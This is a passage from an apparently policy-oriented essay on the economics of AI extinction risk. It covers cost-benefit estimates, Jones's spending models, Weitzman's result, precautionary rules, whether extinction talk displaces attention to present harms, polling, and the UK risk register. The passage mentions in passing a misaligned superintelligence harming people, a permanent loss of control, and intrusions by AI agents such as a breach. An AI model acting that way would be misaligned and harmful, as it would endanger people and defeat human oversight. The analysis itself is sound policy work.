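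Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they mostly use Toby Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Ord's 10% for AI covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, but they count all of it as mass death.

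They propose a programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and, they expect, cut the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
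3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit. Under assumptions the two researchers consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

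The case for the programme depends on the 0.1 points. To defend that figure, they ask readers to imagine many versions of our world consistent with what we know, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but nobody can check whether the programme meets it. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

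The result also gives less support to work on AI than it first seems to, because the whole programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. Only about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest would pay for pandemic measures such as prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Shulman and Thornley show that these measures are worth having even if they only make another COVID-19 less likely, since one estimate put the cost of that pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion.

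Taken separately, and on the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of 5 billion deaths by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a modest requirement. The two estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote, so there may have been cheap, useful work that nobody had done. But they don't separately estimate how much the AI work would reduce the risk.

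### A worked example

Extinction simplifies the calculation because it would kill everyone. In a country of 340 million people, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 34,000 lives in expectation. That is worth $442 billion at an illustrative $13 million per statistical life, or $483 billion at the current official value of $14.2 million.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected American lives saved | Value at $13 million each | Value at $14.2 million each |
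|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $442 billion | $483 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $4.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $44 million | $48 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.34 | $4.4 million | $4.8 million |

Updating the value of a life changes the result by only 9%, while moving down the table changes it by a factor of a million. It is hard to estimate how much risk a given programme removes, and nobody can check the estimate afterwards, so an advocate who is free to choose the figure can make almost any project pass a cost-benefit test.

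The table includes only the benefit to Americans, so it understates the benefit to the world. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $483 billion to the United States but only $7.1 billion to a country of 5 million people, although it protects everyone on Earth. A measure that is too expensive for any single country may therefore be worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

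### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the total budget should be. He begins with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. Spread over 10 or 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year, without accounting for how well the spending works.

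In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly as much as the consumption given up. If $s$ is the share of income spent, this gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V.$$

Here $\delta$ is the extinction risk, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at about 180 years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

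The full model gives higher answers. Its baseline is a 1% risk, half of which spending cannot remove, and Jones assumes that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the rest. The best budget is then 15.8% of output every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% with a baseline risk of 0.5%, and to zero with a risk of 0.1%. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, in which the best budget averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in the 33% where the risk was very low, the spending was ineffective, or both.

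"I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told Gilson (2026), adding that it was far more than anyone spends now. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of US output, or over $310 billion a year, is justified in most cases.

The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life he starts from. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at present incomes. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version appears to add up spending over ten years but value life in single years, which would overstate the benefit roughly tenfold.

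A simpler calculation gives a more cautious answer. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points. A budget of that size might still be worthwhile if the spending were more effective than he assumes, but his model doesn't show that it would be.

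The simulations in which optimal spending is zero don't count against a small monitoring office, though, because the model treats the effectiveness of spending as known, and part of the office's job would be to find out how effective it is. The model also doesn't examine whether AI would be dangerous. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

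### The benefits that a halt would forgo

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when people should stop developing AI altogether. He imagined AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and calculated the largest risk worth taking.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, $\gamma$ (gamma). When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being from consumption has a ceiling, and someone in a rich country may already be fairly close to it. The answer also depends on whether AI would help people live longer. In the last column of the table, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

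| $\gamma$ | Largest acceptable extinction risk, faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones thinks the lower rows are more sensible, since in the top one people risk human extinction to get richer. With $\gamma$ at 2, even an AI system that delivered unlimited consumption at once would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and sets $\gamma$ at 2 should stop AI if it only makes people richer, but continue if it also doubles their lifespans.

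Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution either. When Jones gives later years more weight, the acceptable risk of extinction in the case of unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates alone. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

These thresholds assume a choice between using AI now and never using it, whereas most proposals for a halt would delay its use. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. One extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause and finds that people should accept less risk from AI if the economy can grow without it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd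 Lensman showing that gradual adoption may be best when the harms of a new technology are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, however, have argued that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

If AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay in developing it would result in the deaths of 0.5% of the population, or 1.7 million Americans. A ten-year delay would therefore have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 5 percentage points to save as many people as it lost. The required reduction would be smaller if measured in years of life, since extinction would kill children as well as the old, and smaller still if the medical benefits turned out to be modest. This objection doesn't apply to monitoring, because monitoring doesn't delay AI.

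### Weitzman's result

When economists average over possible losses, the average can depend almost entirely on the outcomes they know least about. Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He supposed that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and said their crudeness was his point.

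His argument depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a 1-in-10 chance, a $100 billion loss a 1-in-100 chance, and so on. Each adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the later contributions would shrink to $100 million, $10 million and so on, and the total would stay close to $1 billion. Statisticians say the first pattern has a fat tail.

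Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary raises the estimated probability of extreme ones. Under a bell curve, the chance of a result five or more standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the true spread is three times as wide, the probability rises to about 1 in 200. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but extreme events are rare, so researchers have few to learn from. Weitzman concluded that the vaguer the small probability of a disaster, the harder it is to justify ignoring it.

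He combined this uncertainty with the assumption that people mind each further loss more as they get poorer. His result, the Dismal Theorem, is that the expected loss can grow without limit and outweigh the effect of discounting. Nordhaus (2010) explains that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, but where it does, standard cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied.

Weitzman's theorem doesn't apply directly to a calculation that counts only living people, because the loss can't exceed everyone's death. Weitzman knew that his own losses might have a limit, something like the value of civilisation, but thought it too high to matter in practice. His warning against treating an unknown probability as zero still applies, and it is a good reason to fund research that could narrow the range of estimates. It gives little reason to put AI first, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war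 also carry uncertain chances of catastrophe, and the theorem doesn't help in judging whether a particular treaty or safety programme would work.

### Guarding against the worst case

A cost-benefit analyst can't calculate the expected harm from extinction without at least a rough probability. One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that this is generally a bad rule for regulators, because following it is likely to leave people worse off. One exception he makes is for worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then recommend the same precautions. Elsewhere he has argued that regulators might do best to follow maximin when a catastrophe is possible and they can't estimate its probability.

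Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has odd implications for extinction from AI. If a ministry does nothing, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. If it opens a monitoring office, the analysts may miss the danger, so the worst outcome is that everyone dies and the ministry has also paid for the office. Strict maximin would therefore rule out the office. It would favour a halt to AI development only if the halt made extinction impossible, and one secret laboratory might be enough to defeat a treaty.

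A halt has worst cases too. People might face an engineered disease without a vaccine that AI could have designed. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects more generally that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) offers a looser, more useful rule. It supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and unknown probabilities call for different treatment from known ones. The second reason applies especially well to extinction risk. It supports funding that a new minister can't easily cancel, which is much of what continuing attention requires.

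A small chance of extinction doesn't settle how much precaution a government should take. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, called his closing paragraphs on the subject a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from specialists in decision theory.

### Tiny probabilities and large budgets

Weitzman's result and the worst-case rules both bring back Pascal's mugging, since a terrible enough scenario, however unlikely, could justify spending the whole budget to prevent it. Counting only living people limits the stakes. At $14.2 million per life, cutting the chance that all Americans die by one in a trillion is worth about $4,800. If Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives counted equally, the same cut would save an expected 10,000 lives, worth $142 billion.

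Even with a limit on the stakes, many separate claims can add up to a large sum. Suppose advocates for a thousand speculative dangers each promise to cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. Each promise is worth $4.8 billion to the United States, and together they are worth $4.8 trillion, about 15% of the country's annual output. But a treasury can check the promises against its own estimate of the total risk from these dangers. The promises add up to a cut of 0.1 percentage points. If the treasury puts the total risk at only 0.01%, at least nine-tenths of the promised reduction can't be real.

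The benefits of two programmes can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. A treasury that values each proposal as if it were the only one will therefore pay too much.

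These checks can't distinguish a programme that cuts the risk by one in a million, which is worth $4.8 billion, from one that cuts it by one in a billion, which is worth $4.8 million. When nobody can verify the claims, it makes sense to start with the smaller sum and ask the staff for evidence before increasing it.

Discounting also reduces the value of distant benefits. US agencies have used annual rates between 2% and 7%. A cut of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of extinction, worth $483 billion today, is worth $359 billion at a 3% rate if the benefit comes in ten years, or $245 billion at 7%. If it comes in fifty years, it is worth $110 billion at 3% and $16 billion at 7%. These differences could determine whether an expensive programme is worth funding. But even the largest of these reductions is about thirtyfold, while plausible guesses about how much a programme would achieve can differ by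 a factor of thousands.

### What each budget would have to achieve

Nobody can measure how much risk a programme removes, but an official can calculate how much it would have to remove to justify its cost. The table shows this break-even cut in extinction risk for three budgets. The calculation uses $14.2 million per life, counts only Americans and ignores discounting. The monitoring office would cost $20 million a year for five years, and the cost of the halt is invented. The last two columns show the same cut as a share of the total risk of extinction from AI by 2100, using the 2022 tournament's estimates.

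| Budget | Cut needed | Share of a 0.38% risk (superforecasters) | Share of a 3% risk (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring office, $100 million | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1% of US output for ten years, $3.1 trillion | 0.064 points | 17% | 2% |
| Halt costing $15 trillion | 0.31 points | 82% | 10% |

If the benefit comes in fifty years and the discount rate is 3%, each programme has to remove about 4.4 times as much risk to break even. The office would then need to remove 1/42,000 of the risk the superforecasters estimate, which still seems achievable for a few good analysts whose warnings a government takes seriously. Spending 1% of output would have to remove about three-quarters of that risk. The halt couldn't break even on the superforecasters' estimate even if it removed all the risk, and on the experts' estimate it would have to remove almost half.

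A programme can break even and still be a worse use of money than another. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, that showing how AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't settle whether preventing it should be a priority. Suppose a road-safety scheme can save lives for $1 million each. The monitoring office breaks even if it saves 7 lives in expectation, but to beat the road scheme it has to save more than 100, which means cutting the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 3.4 million. That may well be possible. By the same standard, the $3.1 trillion budget would have to cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points, more than twice the total risk the superforecasters estimated. No road scheme could spend that much and keep saving lives for $1 million each, so the real standard would be lower, but smaller programmes against other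 dangers should still be funded first.

A much higher estimate of the risk would reverse that order. If MIRI's 90% estimate were right, a halt with an even chance of working would cut the risk of extinction by 45 percentage points, which would justify almost any economic cost. At 3%, the same halt would cut the risk by 1.5 points. That would still be worth far more than $15 trillion, but not enough to make up for a ten-year delay if AI could have halved the death rate in the meantime.

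## Whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms

A monitoring office that costs $20 million a year may also delay help for people whom AI systems are harming now, if talk of extinction takes up the time of ministers, journalists and voters. That delay belongs in $c$, the cost of paying attention in the threshold formula. A long enough delay would outweigh the case for even a small office, so the distraction argument matters to people who want only monitoring as well as to those who want a halt.

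### The argument and its premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
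- Political leaders focus their bills on AI systems that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, but by playing down the dangers of their products. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks, which would be surprising if the company wanted to keep the public talking about danger. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one on catastrophic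 risk.

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to another. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that a waste of effort.

These replies weaken the argument as stated, but its conclusion could still be true. Talk of extinction could distract people without any of the four effects, because a reporter who spends a week on one story can't spend it on another. Newsom's signature shows that California hadn't forgotten present harms, but it doesn't show what else legislators would have passed if they had never debated catastrophe. One of the paper's seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

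Part of the dispute comes from measuring distraction in different ways. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours on AI one year, all of it on present harms. The next year it spends 20 hours, 8 on extinction and 12 on present harms. A critic can say that the share of time for present harms fell from 100% to 60%, and a defender can say that the hours rose. But the second year should be compared with what the committee would have done that year without the extinction debate. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the time on present harms to 15 hours, the debate took 3 hours away from them, even though they got 2 hours more than the year before.

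The answer may also differ for public concern, news coverage, lawmaking and funding. An experiment can test whether reading about extinction risk makes people care less about bias, but finding out what journalists, legislators and funders did requires records of articles, hearings and grants.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to extinction risk reduces public concern about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

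Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

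Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

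| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is. In the first study, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms too. In the third study, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, and rated the impact of both, if they happened, about the same.

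Critics can fairly cite the second study's −0.42, although it narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the headlines are unlikely to have lowered its American participants' ratings by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, while participants in the third study rated all the statements. Repeating the third study in Britain would show whether the country made the difference.

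The experiments also don't capture the trade-offs that policymakers face, and more participants wouldn't change that. Someone filling in rating scales can mark every danger as serious, whereas a legislature that adds a hearing on one subject may have to drop another. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following a story for weeks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the questions about political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open.

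### Do worries compete?

People might be able to worry about only so much, so that a new fear displaces an old one. Or one fear about AI might make people more receptive to others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes the second view and cites the Zurich experiments.

Opinion polls fit the second view better. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while fear for jobs has kept growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report (Saad,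 2026), found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Fear of extinction from AI and fear of losing jobs to it have both grown. If fear of extinction used up people's capacity to worry, fear for their jobs should have fallen, so a large displacement is hard to believe. A small one is possible, because fear for jobs might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The trends also don't prove that one fear increases the other, since better AI systems would increase both.

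Environmental politics offers a longer record. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. In richer countries, its share of deaths fell over the same three decades in which climate change became a leading political issue, which is some evidence against the argument that climate change has taken attention away from it. But here too, there is no comparison with what would have happened without the attention to climate change, and those countries had begun to control air pollution before they turned to the climate.

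Researchers could test public concern better by following the same people for several months and repeatedly asking them to divide 100 points among dangers, so that giving more to one means taking from another. Some would receive regular news about extinction risk from AI, and others would receive news unrelated to AI. The critics would be right about public concern if the points added to extinction came from AI's present harms, such as fraud and discrimination, but not if they came from other dangers, such as asteroids or crime.

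### Widespread fear, low priority

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Someone who sees a moderate risk may still think destruction unlikely, so the two polls don't show that fear grew by ten points.

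People give such answers when a pollster brings up the subject. When Gallup instead asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about half a percent mention AI or advancing technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report that figure, describe AI as an issue of high concern and low salience: many people worry about it when asked, but few rank it above other issues. They suspect that most of the half percent have something local in mind, such as a data centre. The day before the November 2026 midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. In a separate poll, 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

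If so few voters put any AI issue first, algorithmic bias has little public attention to lose to extinction risk. Both compete for attention mainly with everyday concerns such as grocery prices.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which worries about AI might move people to act. They worry about extinction and wanted to know how to win public support for regulation. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as important.

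Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. They also don't measure how many people would sign a petition or call a representative. Still, if people find extinction less compelling than jobs, a campaign about extinction seems unlikely to draw many supporters away from campaigns about jobs. Google search data also suggest this. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025,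 when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who fear extinction should campaign on nearer harms. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophe. They acknowledge that legislators might instead pass only age limits for chatbots.

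### The Coxon resignation in the news

Less than a year later, a warning about extinction did capture public attention. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes his later interviews with CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and WIRED. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had given similar warnings for years, said in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* that the message "never broke containment until now".

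In their 2026 follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the summer's intrusions by AI agents, including the Hugging Face breach. They write that those incidents made a few headlines and drew orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon did. They find the difference easy to explain, since hacks are in the news every day and the Hugging Face breach did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is visceral, and the public was also learning that many AI executives thought it a serious possibility and kept developing AI anyway.

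This is good evidence that journalists and readers find extinction more gripping than a security failure, but it isn't evidence of displacement. The breach happened in July and the resignation in September, so Coxon's warning can't explain why newspapers showed little interest in the breach over the summer.

Coxon's warning about extinction may even have revived interest in present harms. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says Coxon "lit a match" to worrying developments that had failed to attract the world's attention on their own. A vice president at the security company Quest Software said that the Anthropic posts and the breach had together changed his conversations with customers, who were now preparing to be hacked. At Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, staff decided to review all risk-management systems after about half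 of the customers on that week's calls raised anxieties about AI. The worry was that a patient might be injected with the wrong drug, not that humanity might go extinct. These are only anecdotes from companies that sell protection against such failures, but they show how a warning about extinction can lead to work on ordinary dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison doesn't settle what else newspapers might have printed that September. Someone could find out by counting articles in the same outlets each day from June to December 2026, sorted by subjects such as extinction, security, fraud, discrimination and jobs. If stories about fraud and discrimination fell below their usual level after 8 September, and fell furthest in the outlets that gave Coxon the most space, coverage of him probably displaced them. The count should also record whether each article about the breach named a company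 as responsible, because coverage could increase even as articles stopped addressing Ball's question of who was in charge.

### Bills, summits and hearings

Grunewald's 2023 analysis, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily, is the main attempt to test the claim about lawmaking. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction, but complained that both sides had asserted their answers without looking for evidence.

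Legislators and officials do not appear to have lost interest in present harms after the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months later in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that month that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns.

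Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is the best evidence that attention to extinction risk does displace attention to present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit doesn't usually discuss habitat loss either. But the defence works only if those other bodies do address present harms, and ministers who had just attended a summit on one set of dangers might well have felt that they had dealt with AI.

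*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords still accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. The article objects that neither the existential fears nor these immediate issues properly capture harms in poorer countries, and it mentions misinformation in Kenya before large language models. If that is right, a count of bills in Washington and London would miss much of what the critics care about.

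Grunewald's evidence makes it implausible that talk of extinction drove present harms off the agenda in 2023. It can't show whether there was a smaller loss of attention, because bills take little effort to introduce and most never become law, while committee and staff time is scarcer.

The time taken from present harms also depends on the proposal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of artificial superintelligence, and a hearing on that bill would do little about present harms. Senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted by Common Dreams, asked for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", which a single hearing could consider for both extinction risk and present harms.

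American state legislatures could provide a much better test. Researchers could record how many hours each legislature spent on different AI harms from 2021 to 2026, and which bills it passed. Some will have debated extinction risk early, some late and some hardly at all. If time spent on present harms grew more slowly in states that had just begun to debate extinction risk than in similar states that hadn't, the difference would be a fair estimate of the displacement. The researchers would have to check that the two groups of states had followed similar trends beforehand, since a legislature that debates extinction risk may be more interested in AI generally.

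### Grants and budgets

Grunewald also looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of organisations that work on present harms. Three recipients had grants from before and after extinction became prominent:

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
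| Ford, DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years |

Annual funding nearly quadrupled under the first grant and rose by 65% and 75% under the other two. Ten American philanthropies also announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they did not say over what period.

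A collapse in funding would have shown up in these figures. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been well under way before the extinction statement, and three grants are a very small sample. The foundations also had long-standing commitments to social justice and were never likely to move their money to superintelligence research. Displacement is more plausible where one body funds both kinds of work, such as a government research council or a university department that can hire only one more AI specialist.

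Grunewald used a statistical model of Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, people and organisations. For ten, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. There were clear increases for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and clear decreases for "copyright" and "AI ethics". Well-known critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during the debate. The debate may therefore have helped these critics more than the causes they spoke for. The model is crude, and many other things affected searches for all four, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to treat a critic's fame, or a grant to a famous critic's institute, as proof that a harm is getting attention.

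Research councils keep the records needed to settle whether funding for extinction risk displaces funding for present harms. An auditor could trace each new grant on extinction risk to the budget it came from, and check whether applications on discrimination or privacy had become less likely to succeed with the same review scores. A ministry that opens a monitoring office could make displacement much easier to check by publishing which of the office's analysts were new hires and which had moved from other teams. If two had moved from the fraud team, for example, the office would have displaced work on fraud.

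## How governments rank and track extinction risk

Governments ranked disasters long before anyone asked them to consider AI. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, and the latest edition came out on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of a classified assessment (UK government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026), so a danger missing from it may still appear in the classified version.

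### How Britain scores a disaster

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each of 95 risks, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then give it two scores:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
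| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

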